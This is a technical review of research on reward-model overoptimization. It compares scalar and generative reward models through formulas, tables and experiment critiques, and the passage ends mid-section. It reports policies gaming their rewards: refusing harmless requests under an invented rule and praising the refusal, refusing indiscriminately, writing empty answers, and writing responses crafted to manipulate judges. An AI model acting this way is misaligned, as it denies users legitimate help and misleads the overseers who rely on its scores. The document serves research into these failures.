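# Overoptimization under generative and scalar reward models: the controlled comparisons

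## What are scalar and generative reward models, and what is overoptimization?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training language models on people's preferences. Asking people to grade every answer during training would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. The policy is the model that learns from those scores. Because the reward model is only an approximation, a policy that trains against it for long enough often learns to write answers that the reward model overrates. The scores keep rising while the answers get worse by the standard that the reward model approximates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure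 stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A traditional, or scalar, reward model returns a single number for each answer. Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they are language models that give their verdict as text, and some write out a chain of reasoning first. The best-controlled evidence on whether this reasoning helps when a policy trains against the reward model comes from two studies, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). They rank reasoning and non-reasoning reward models in opposite orders. Neither study includes a scalar reward model in the strict sense, so it matters exactly what each form computes.

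### Training on a learned reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the standard three-step recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers first train the language model on human-written example answers. They then collect comparisons between the model's answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model, also called the policy, to score well with the reward model.

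*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the comparisons with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer reply acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick run-through, and advises picking the one or two points the audience should remember. Suppose most raters prefer the warmer reply, here and in similar cases. The reward model learns to score such replies higher. The policy then generates new replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

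At first this probably improves the advice. But the reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons, and if sympathy was the feature that best predicted the raters' choices in them, the policy can keep raising its score by adding sympathy long after this has stopped helping the user. The comparisons are also noisy. In the GPT-3 work, the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

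### From a single number to a written verdict

A language model normally ends in a layer that turns its internal state into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. To make a scalar reward model, developers remove that layer and attach a small new one, the scalar head, that outputs one number, usually read at the last token of the answer. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt with the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

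P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the warm reply scores 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5, the model predicts that a rater will prefer the warm reply with probability σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the rater does so and 1.70 if the rater picks the blunt reply, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would change neither the prediction nor the loss. The raw scores of two reward models are therefore not comparable until someone puts them on a common scale.

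This form is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a scalar reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained with exactly this loss, in a single pass through the human preference data.

A direct-answer judge keeps the vocabulary layer and answers a question about the response in a token or two. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution was correct. As the score, they used the probability the model assigned to "Yes" rather than the printed word, so it can take any value between 0 and 1.

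Liu and colleagues do something similar with grades. Their judges rate a response with a whole number from 0 to 9, and the reward is the expected score,

s = Σ x · p(x)

where x runs over the possible grades and p(x) is the probability that the judge gives to each. Say the judge puts probability 0.6 on a 7, 0.3 on an 8 and 0.1 on a 4. The reward is 4.2 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 7.0. For a slightly different response the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward 7.1. Printed as text, the most likely grade is 7 both times, but the policy receives two different rewards.

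So a direct-answer judge read in this way, like a scalar reward model, takes a prompt and a response, runs once, and returns one continuous number. The scalar model computes that number with a new set of weights, the scalar head, which learns only from preference pairs, while the direct-answer judge reuses the model's existing mechanism for predicting text. This difference could well affect what a policy can exploit, but it is narrower than the words "scalar" and "generative" suggest.

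A reasoning judge differs even more from a scalar reward model. It writes an analysis of the response, then gives a verdict that depends on that analysis. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the appeal with a word problem about streaming subscriptions. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each" and so counts the price of one service instead of two. A conventional classifier gave this wrong solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The reasoning version of their verifier worked through the steps, found the error, and gave 0.0015. This is a single chosen example, and no policy was being trained against either verifier.

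A reasoning judge can produce a different analysis and a different score each time it runs on the same response, whereas a scalar head always returns the same number. Zhang and colleagues make use of this variation by averaging over 32 written analyses. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that gives whole-number grades from 1 to 10, and adds up the grades from several runs to get a finer and steadier score. Reasoning also requires more computation. In the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, hosting the reasoning judges took as many machines as training the policy.

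Some systems combine features of both types. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compare two responses either immediately or after reasoning. It first gives a verdict in a single token, "A" or "B", which it learns to do through a Bradley-Terry loss on the token probabilities. If its confidence is low, the system appends the word "tie" to the prompt, and the same network reasons at length before it decides. On three standard benchmarks, the larger version averaged 77.6 with first-token verdicts alone and 84.2 with reasoning alone. These scores measure static accuracy, meaning agreement with reference labels on a fixed set of responses. They don't show how well either mode would work as the source of a policy's reward.

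Any of these forms can be pointwise or pairwise. A pointwise reward model scores each response by itself, and a pairwise one compares two responses and picks the better. Liu and colleagues use pointwise judges in their main experiments, while Raychev and colleagues use pairwise judges throughout.

### Three ways to optimize against a reward model

Best-of-n selection samples n answers to a prompt from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. Raising n increases the optimization pressure on the reward model, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the model scores too highly.

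*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which changes the policy itself. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Rewards of 6, 7, 7 and 8 become about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, and so do rewards of 8.6, 8.7, 8.7 and 8.8. A difference of a tenth of a grade can therefore change the policy as much as a difference of a whole grade, so it matters whether the judge returns a continuous score or a rounded one. Liu and colleagues use GRPO with groups of eight.

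Online direct preference optimization (online DPO) needs no numerical reward. The policy writes two answers, a judge picks the winner, and the algorithm minimizes

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(winner) / π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π₀(loser))])

Here π is the probability of an answer under the current policy, π₀ is its probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the starting model, and β is a constant that controls how tightly the loss ties the policy to that copy. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with β times a log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. In offline DPO the pairs come from a fixed dataset. Online DPO draws fresh pairs from the policy as it changes, so the judge has to compare new kinds of text throughout training. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) traces the use of a language model as the live judge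 to work by Guo and colleagues from the same year. Raychev and colleagues train their policies this way, showing the judge each pair in both orders and dropping the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. The policy is trained only on which answer won, without the judge's degree of confidence.

### The gold-reference experiment

Measuring overoptimization requires a measure of quality that the policy does not train on. Human raters could provide one, but tracing a whole curve takes a great many ratings. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. It had 6 billion parameters and came from the GPT-3 work described above.

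The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an earlier algorithm related to GRPO. At each stage they scored the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model. The experiment treats the gold score as correct, so a gap between the two scores means that the proxy failed to learn how the gold model scores answers.

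Their paper lists the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected, as n grew, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
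| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten answers to choose from, the proxy gives its highest score to the right one. With a hundred, it gives its highest score to a tornado, and the gold score drops below zero. In the last row, the gold model rates the pothole above the sponge. The gold model is also a reward model with errors of its own, and "gold" only means that the experiment treats its scores as correct. Gao and colleagues warn that results for single questions vary like this, and that the clean pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

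To draw those averages as a curve they needed a horizontal axis, and chose the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. Take the answers that the optimized policy writes, compute for each the logarithm of how much more likely it has become than it was at the start, and average: that is the KL divergence. It is zero before any optimization. For best-of-n it follows directly from n, as log n − (n − 1)/n, so that 1,000 samples correspond to about 6 units and 60,000 to about 10. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R fits two simple formulas:

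best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strong the later decline is. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before extending the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula's predictions held up. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to that point.

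Gao and colleagues conclude that the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy will keep rewarding length at extremes where it no longer helps. Random noise alone would not make the gold score fall if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting answers whose proxy score is one point higher would still raise the expected gold score, though by less than a point. The gain would be Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points, or half a point if the two variances are equal.

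Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller policy but reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

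All the reward models in the experiment, including the gold one, had scalar heads and came from the GPT-3 family, so the curves are evidence about scalar reward models and offer no comparison with generative ones. The experiment also does not capture any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and they advised caution in extending the curves to policies that can.

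### Reading a curve

The best-of-n formula makes it easy to say what a better reward model would look like. Written out, the gold score is αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α / 2β

and putting that value back into the formula gives the height of the peak,

R = α² / 4β

(One caption in the paper prints α/2β as the maximum score, but that is where the peak lies and not how high it is.)

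With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero by d = 10. Halving β to 0.05 moves the peak out to d = 10 and doubles its height to 5. The policy can then travel twice as far before optimizing against the proxy starts to lower the gold score, and it gains twice as much by that point. These values keep the arithmetic simple, but in practice reaching d = 5 would take some 200 billion samples per prompt. At d = 1 the two gold scores are 0.90 and 0.95, so an experiment that stopped there could easily miss that one proxy is far more robust than the other.

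For reinforcement learning, the same steps give a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height βd. The exponential makes the peak sensitive to the ratio α/β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

Any comparison of reward models, whether or not its curves obey these formulas, offers three things to read off.

*Peak height* is the highest gold score the policy reaches during a run. Because gold scores are noisy, the highest one tends to overstate how well the policy did, so Raychev and colleagues also report the average of each run's five highest scores.

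*Peak position* is how far the policy had gone when it reached the peak, measured in training steps or KL divergence. KL divergences are comparable only within one optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a peak at a larger KL divergence under a different method is weak evidence about the reward model.

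*Post-peak fall* is how much of its peak score the policy has lost by the end of the run. For the best-of-n curve, it equals β(d − α/2β)² if the run ends at a distance d that is past the peak. If both example runs stop at d = 8, the one with β = 0.1 has lost 0.9 points from its peak of 2.5, while the one with β = 0.05 is still climbing. A fall of zero may therefore mean only that the run was too short. This is a real concern in the data, because the six strongest configurations that Raychev and colleagues list all peak at step 420 or later, in runs of about 460 steps.

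The judge that produces the higher peak score can also produce the lower final score. Raychev and colleagues trained the same policy against two reasoning judges of equal size, one off the shelf and the other further trained as a judge. They report gold quality as an Elo rating, which converts wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons into points. The policy with the specially trained judge peaked higher, at 803 points, but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy with the off-the-shelf judge stood at 542. A developer with a gold reference would have stopped the first run near its peak and kept the better policy. Without one, the developer has only the proxy score and can't tell from its rise that the peak has passed.

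## Have the two been compared fairly on the same policy?

No published experiment appears to have fully matched a generative and a scalar reward model while also tracking gold quality through training. Several groups have trained the same policy separately against each kind of reward model and found that the generative one produced the better policy. But the better-matched experiments report only final scores, which don't show where a policy's quality peaked or how much it fell afterwards. The experiments that track quality through training also changed things other than the type of reward model.

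### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to find out whether the form of the reward model, by itself, changes how far a policy can train before its answers get worse. Everything else has to stay the same:

- Both reward models start from the same base model, at the same size. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies lose less gold score as optimization continues, so a difference in size could pass for an effect of form.
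- Both learn from the same preference labels. Reasoning judges often also learn from written analyses by a stronger model, which is extra information that the scalar model never receives.
- The policy starts from the same checkpoint and trains on the same prompts.
- The training algorithm is the same, including the step that turns a verdict into a reward.
- Regularization has the same strength in practice. PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, so one coefficient is a light restraint when rewards range over ten points and a heavy one when they lie between 0 and 1.
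- Both runs last long enough to pass their peaks.

The step that turns a verdict into a reward is hard to match across the two kinds of model. PPO and GRPO need a number for each answer, which a scalar model supplies directly, but a pairwise judge only compares two answers. According to *RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards from generative models, developers typically show the judge the policy's answer beside a reference answer and use the probability that it prefers the policy's answer as the reward. This reward always lies between 0 and 1.

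A scalar model could also supply a probability as the reward, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into one. If the reference scores 1, answers that score 2, 4 and 8 get rewards of 0.73, 0.95 and 0.999. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to raise a score from 4 to 8 when it is trained on raw scores, but almost none after the conversion. If a reward model makes its worst mistakes at extreme scores, the conversion alone could reduce overoptimization, whichever kind of model produced the scores. An experiment that uses raw scores for the scalar model and bounded probabilities for the generative one can't separate the effect of the conversion from the effect of the model type.

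The experiment should then report gold scores throughout training, with several random seeds for each reward model. With only one seed, a late fall in the gold score could be due to the reward model or to an unlucky run. Even the gold curves from Raychev and colleagues each show a single run, not an average.

The gold reference also shouldn't share more biases with one reward model than with the other. Suppose it is a language model that scores long answers too highly, and the generative judge does the same while the scalar model doesn't. The policy trained against the generative judge will then look better than it is.

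### Final scores from policies trained against both kinds

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, came closest to matching the reward models themselves. They started all of them from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained them on human comparisons from one dataset. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, first analysed each pair of answers ten times, and they dropped every pair on which no analysis reached the human verdict. About 6,000 pairs remained for models that only pick a winner, and 4,000 for models that also grade the strength of the preference. The filter removes the pairs that a reasoning model finds hardest, which may favour reasoning judges.

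Hong and colleagues compared a Bradley-Terry scalar model with several generative judges. Two judges learned to write short rationales by copying either human annotators or QwQ-32B. The Think-RM judges learned to reason at much greater length, then went through reinforcement learning with rewards for correct verdicts. Hong and colleagues used each model to train a policy on 3,000 prompts and had GPT-4 judge the policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

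| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.54 | 31.11 | 2,296 |
| Scalar | 27.49 | 33.14 | 2,300 |
| Judge, human-written rationales | 31.85 | 40.30 | 2,430 |
| Judge, model-written rationales | 31.72 | 41.06 | 2,408 |
| Think-RM, picks a winner | 31.56 | 47.20 | 2,838 |
| Think-RM, grades the preference | 31.94 | 42.68 | 2,574 |

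After correcting for length, the policies trained with the four generative judges all had win rates about four points higher than the policy trained with the scalar model. Longer reasoning did no better than short rationales on that measure. The policy trained with the Think-RM judge that picks a winner had by far the highest raw win rate, but its answers were 24% longer than the starting policy's, so part of its advantage may come from having learned to write more.

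The four-point gap is hard to credit to the form of the reward model, because Hong and colleagues also changed how the reward reached the policy. GRPO works from the distance between an answer's reward and the group average, which equals the average of the answer's differences from every answer in the group:

r_i − r̄ = (1/G) Σ_j (r_i − r_j)

where G is the size of the group, four in this experiment. For the scalar model, Hong and colleagues used ordinary scores. For the judges, they put a pairwise verdict in place of each difference, and when the Think-RM judge only picked a winner, they divided the verdict by the length of its reasoning, so that a long deliberation counted for less.

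The same formula could be used with the scalar model by recording which of two answers it scored higher. The results do not include that run, which would show how much of the gap comes from the pairwise reward and how much from the judge. They also give only one set of final scores for each policy, so it is unclear whether any policy had already passed its peak.

*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents a generative reward model that rewrites answers rather than judging them. It learns to turn the rejected answer in a preference pair into the preferred one, and to reproduce the preferred answer unchanged. The reward comes from comparing the policy's answer with the reward model's output token by token. Tokens get +1 for as long as the two agree. After the first disagreement, each token that differs from what the reward model would have generated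 gets −1, and the rest get 0.

Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B with PPO on three tasks: safety dialogue, dialogue summaries and summaries of longer posts. The scalar baseline used the same preference data and codebase. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the policies trained with token-by-token rewards beat the scalar-trained ones 76.9% of the time on average across the six combinations of model and task. A second version adds up the token rewards so that PPO receives one number per answer, as it does from a scalar model. This version matches the baseline more closely, and its average win rate was 73.5%.

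The safety results are more informative about overoptimization, because Zhou and colleagues also scored the policies with a separate helpfulness model that was not used in training. A policy that learns to refuse everything looks safe but scores badly on helpfulness.

| Reward used in training | Gemma-2B: helpfulness | Gemma-2B: safety win rate | Llama2-7B: helpfulness | Llama2-7B: safety win rate |
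|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | −3.45 | 0.50 | −2.65 | 0.50 |
| Scalar | −9.57 | 0.59 | −12.23 | 0.60 |
| Rewriting model, summed | −9.16 | 0.71 | −8.22 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting model, per token | −4.14 | 0.88 | −4.03 | 0.81 |

The scalar-trained policies began refusing indiscriminately, with only a small gain in safety, while those trained with per-token rewards kept most of their helpfulness. But when Gemma-2B was trained on the sum of those rewards, its helpfulness fell almost as far as under the scalar model. So for this smaller policy, nearly all the protection against refusals came from assigning rewards to individual tokens rather than from using a generative reward model. The summed reward did help Llama2-7B, but it recovered less than half of the helpfulness that the scalar-trained policy had lost.

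The rewriting model also has its own exploit. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the negative rewards, the policy often learned to write nothing, because an empty answer has no tokens to penalize. Gemma-2B did this in 68.5% of cases and Llama2-7B in 86%.

If generative rewards withstand more optimization, their advantage should grow as optimization pressure increases. Zhou and colleagues also tested a milder procedure than PPO, which samples eight answers, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the policy on it. In safety dialogue, the rewriting model won about 56% of comparisons under this procedure and between 72% and 74% under PPO with the summed reward. In dialogue summaries, it won between 77% and 80% under both. The expected pattern therefore appears in safety dialogue but not in dialogue summaries. The experiment has no gold curve, and although Zhou and colleagues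 repeated the evaluation three times, this doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

The smallest gap comes from a study of online shopping. Jiao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHE*, trained a model for the Chinese retailer Taobao that reads a search query and a product, reasons in five steps, and grades how well they match. They measured macro F1, the average across grades of a score that combines precision and recall. GRPO without either reward model reached 77.04. Adding a scalar reward model raised this to 77.31, and adding a generative one raised it to 77.66.

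With about 13,000 evaluation examples, an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about 0.37 points, slightly more than the 0.35-point gap between the two reward models. This is only a rough guide, because the reported scores are macro F1 rather than accuracy and testing both policies on the same examples makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Still, one final score per policy is weak evidence for a gap this small.

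The policy also probably had little chance to exploit either model. In the full system, the reward model scores only the first two reasoning steps, worth 0.4 of a possible 1.8 points, and human labels determine the rest. Jiao and colleagues report that their generative model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 30,000 judged examples before a round of reinforcement learning. They don't report the scalar model's size or training data, so we can't tell how well the two were matched.

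### When the same data needs a different base model

Even holding the base model fixed can be difficult. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 human comparisons at Nvidia and used them to train both kinds of reward model. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tried to train the generative models from it too, but failed, and concluded that the method needs a base model that already reasons before it answers. They switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a related model that is smaller but already trained to reason, so the scalar and generative models started from bases that differ in both size and reasoning ability.

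The best generative models were more accurate than the best scalar models on two fixed test sets, scoring 84.2% against 82.4% on RM-Bench and 75.1% against 73.7% on JudgeBench. Averaging 32 judgments raised the generative models' scores to 85.5% and 78.6%.

Wang and colleagues then trained policies, but only against scalar reward models. They put the cost of one generative judgment at more than 100 times that of a scalar score, and considered generative models much less practical for reinforcement learning. The study therefore does not compare policies trained against generative models with policies trained against scalar ones.

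Results from Wang and colleagues show that it would be risky to infer how generative and scalar reward models compare from their static scores. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against three scalar models and tested the resulting policies on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which the model scored 62.4 before this training.

| Scalar reward model | RM-Bench accuracy (%) | Policy's Arena Hard score |
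|---|---|---|
| Trained on the multilingual comparisons | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| Trained on the English comparisons | 79.9 | 87.0 |
| Older Nvidia reward model | 70.7 | 80.7 |

The most accurate reward model on RM-Bench produced the weakest policy, by a wide margin. Each policy trained on prompts from its own reward model's training set, and this difference in prompts may explain part of the reversal. JudgeBench did rank the English model first, but it also ranked the older model below the multilingual one. If static accuracy predicts policy quality this poorly among scalar models with closely related bases, a two-point lead for a generative model is very weak evidence about the policy it would train.

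### Experiments with curves

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to offer the missing curves. The team, at ByteDance, trained policies with PPO, followed test scores over thousands of steps, and ranked three sources of reward by resistance to exploitation. Task verifiers, such as programs that run the policy's code against tests, were the most resistant, and scores on the tasks they graded improved throughout. Generative reward models that compare the policy's answer with a known correct one ranked second, with gains until about step 2,800. Generative reward models without a known correct answer ranked last, and test scores on their tasks began to fall after about step 2,100.

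In places, Shen and colleagues label the last of these curves "BT reward model", after Bradley-Terry, which suggests a scalar model. But in the pipeline they describe, the scalar model is used before reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several answers by the supervised model for prompts with no known correct answer. During reinforcement learning, the generative model, not the scalar one, compares the policy's answers with these references. The early decline therefore occurred under a generative reward model with a reference chosen by a scalar one, and either model could have caused it.

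The type of reward also depends on the task. Verifiers scored code. The generative model scored most of the mathematics with correct answers to refer to, and scored creative writing and role-play without them. Creative writing may be easier to fake, so a difference in overoptimization could come from the task rather than the reward. A fair comparison would train the policy on the same prompts under each type of reward.

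Shen and colleagues do show that generative reward models can fail badly. A score of 0.5 from their reward model means it rates the policy's answer as equal to the reference. The policy's answers to about 90% of a large set of new prompts scored above that. When Shen and colleagues read the answers, they found that many were worse than the references and contained tricks that inflated the score. These tricks were more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

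*GRAM* (2025) comes closer to the right design. It trained LLaMA-3.1-8B with PPO against GRAM, a generative reward model, and against several competing reward models, and tracked both the proxy score and the score from an "oracle", the gold reference. With the competing models, the oracle score began to fall early while the proxy score kept rising, whereas with GRAM both rose. A successor, *GRAM-R²* (2025), adds written reasoning and reports the same pattern.

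These are the most direct signs that a generative reward model can delay overoptimization, but they don't isolate the effect of the generative form. Both papers test a whole recipe for building a reward model that generalizes well, and in GRAM-R² the recipe includes training the model on its own output. GRAM-R² also uses the probability of beating a reference answer as its reward. This reward is bounded, which could help a scalar model too. The oracle in GRAM-R² is a discriminative reward model trained on preferences from a separate dataset. It is more likely to share blind spots with a scalar competitor than with GRAM-R², which probably biases the comparison against GRAM-R² and makes its lead somewhat more convincing. However, the runs may have ended before the oracle score peaked.

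*Writing-Zero* (2025) has the same problem to a greater degree. It trained Qwen3-32B-Base on creative writing with a pairwise generative judge and reports strong resistance to reward hacking. But it also introduced its own reinforcement learning algorithm to go with the judge, so the resistance can't be attributed to the judge alone.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection avoids some of these problems. It depends only on which answer scores highest, so converting scores into probabilities doesn't change the selection, and there is no KL penalty to tune. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, which is probably the best-matched comparison of discriminative and generative reward models. It covers 14 subjects, including law and the sciences.

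The discriminative model in Lee and colleagues' study is a classifier that outputs the probability that a solution is correct, in a single pass. It learns from right-or-wrong labels instead of preference pairs, but otherwise resembles a scalar reward model. The generative model writes out a check of the solution, then answers "Yes" or "No". Lee and colleagues built both on the same base models, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, and trained them on solutions to the same questions. They released five seeds of each 14-billion-parameter model. The gold reference is the exact answer key, which is unrelated to either reward model.

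The generative model selected correct answers more often overall, and it did not do notably worse than the alternatives in any subject. The advantage held across three base models and for solutions from several policies. The generative model also needed less data. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each subject, the classifiers lost a lot of accuracy, while the generative models lost little.

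However, Lee and colleagues also trained a generative model to check solutions one step at a time and stop at the first error, and it did worse than the classifiers on the 14 subjects. It tended to reject solutions with a mistake that was later corrected, and the procedure for preparing its training data had removed many of the longer solutions.

Part of the generative model's lead may come from a stronger teacher and from averaging. Unlike the classifier, it was trained on checks written by QwQ-32B and scored each solution by averaging ten separate checks. Scoring a solution took 0.0571 seconds, about 114 times as long as the classifier's 0.0005 seconds.

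The optimization was also mild. Lee and colleagues selected from at most 128 solutions per question, and from 16 in most of their tests. The best-of-n formula gives KL divergences of about 3.9 and 1.8 for these, while Gao and colleagues went to about 10. With so little optimization, the selection mainly tests whether a reward model can recognize a good answer among ordinary ones. It shows much less about how well the model scores answers from a policy trained against it for thousands of steps.

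### Human ratings

None of these studies reports a human evaluation comparing policies trained against scalar and generative reward models. Every such comparison relies on GPT-4, another reward model or a set of labels. Two of the studies collected human ratings, but for other purposes.

Jiao and colleagues had assessors compare search results for 2,000 queries. The assessors preferred the new system to a baseline by margins from 0.61% for queries about alternatives to a product to 12.91% for queries phrased as questions. The ratings apply to the complete system, which combines a generative reward model, human labels and a new training algorithm.

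Shen and colleagues had people score two versions of their larger policy, which has about 150 billion parameters. They scored 67.6 and 64.4 overall, a statistically significant difference. The versions differed in the choice and order of their training prompts, so the scores measure the effect of the training data, not of the reward model.

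## Do judges that reason first hold up better than judges that score directly?

Reasoning judges held up much better by the gold score in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Policies trained against direct-answer judges improved at first and then got worse, while the gold scores of policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters kept rising throughout training. But Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the rising scores and found that they were bad. A policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. The gold judge gave such refusals very high marks, so its scores can't show which kind of judge led to better answers.

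There were good reasons to expect reasoning to help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family as judges and found that they did better when they reasoned first. But according to *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), the benefit depends on the task. Reasoning helps with mathematics and code, where the judge has to check individual steps. It adds little when the better answer is obvious, and it sometimes does harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

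Both of those studies measured static accuracy, not how the judges fare when a policy trains against them.

### The experiment

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale followed Gao and colleagues' design but replaced the scalar models with language models that write their verdicts. Their gold judge is gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, which reasons at its highest effort setting before scoring each response on the 0-to-9 scale. They chose it partly because its reasoning is visible, so smaller judges can learn from it. They decided against a Qwen3 model because the smaller judges were Qwen3 models, and a gold judge from the same family might have favoured them.

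The judges' instructions put precise execution of the user's request first, followed by qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Judges should also treat any response crafted to manipulate them into giving a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues added this rule, along with markers showing where the response begins and ends, because policies in their preliminary runs had produced such responses.

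The gold judge produced about 164,000 training examples by scoring responses from the preference data released with Tulu 3, an openly documented set of models and training recipes. Liu and colleagues used these examples to train direct-answer judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and reasoning judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. They stopped at 8 billion for the reasoning judges because of the cost.

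The two kinds of judge learned different things from the gold judge. A direct-answer judge learned only to predict its score. A reasoning judge learned to imitate its written reasoning as well, a method called distillation. The reasoning judges then went through a round of reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

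The reward is 1 for an exact match, 0.89 for a miss by three points, 0 for a miss by the full nine points, and −1 for an invalid score. This second stage, reinforcement learning, helped mostly by improving formatting. After distillation alone, 5% to 10% of judgments were malformed, for instance because the judge repeated itself or never stopped writing. Reinforcement learning cut this to less than 1%.

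Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 other examples, using Krippendorff's alpha scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter direct-answer judge from 41.73 to 87.82. The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 85.94 and 89.34. A developer choosing by these scores alone would have had little reason to prefer either kind, and would have ranked the large direct-answer judge above the smaller of the two reasoning judges.

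The policies started from three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues trained them with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, which took about five days, on prompts excluded from the judges' training data. At intervals, the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

### Every direct-answer judge failed

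All the policies trained against direct-answer judges ended up severely reward hacking, across all three starting models and all four judge sizes. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell.

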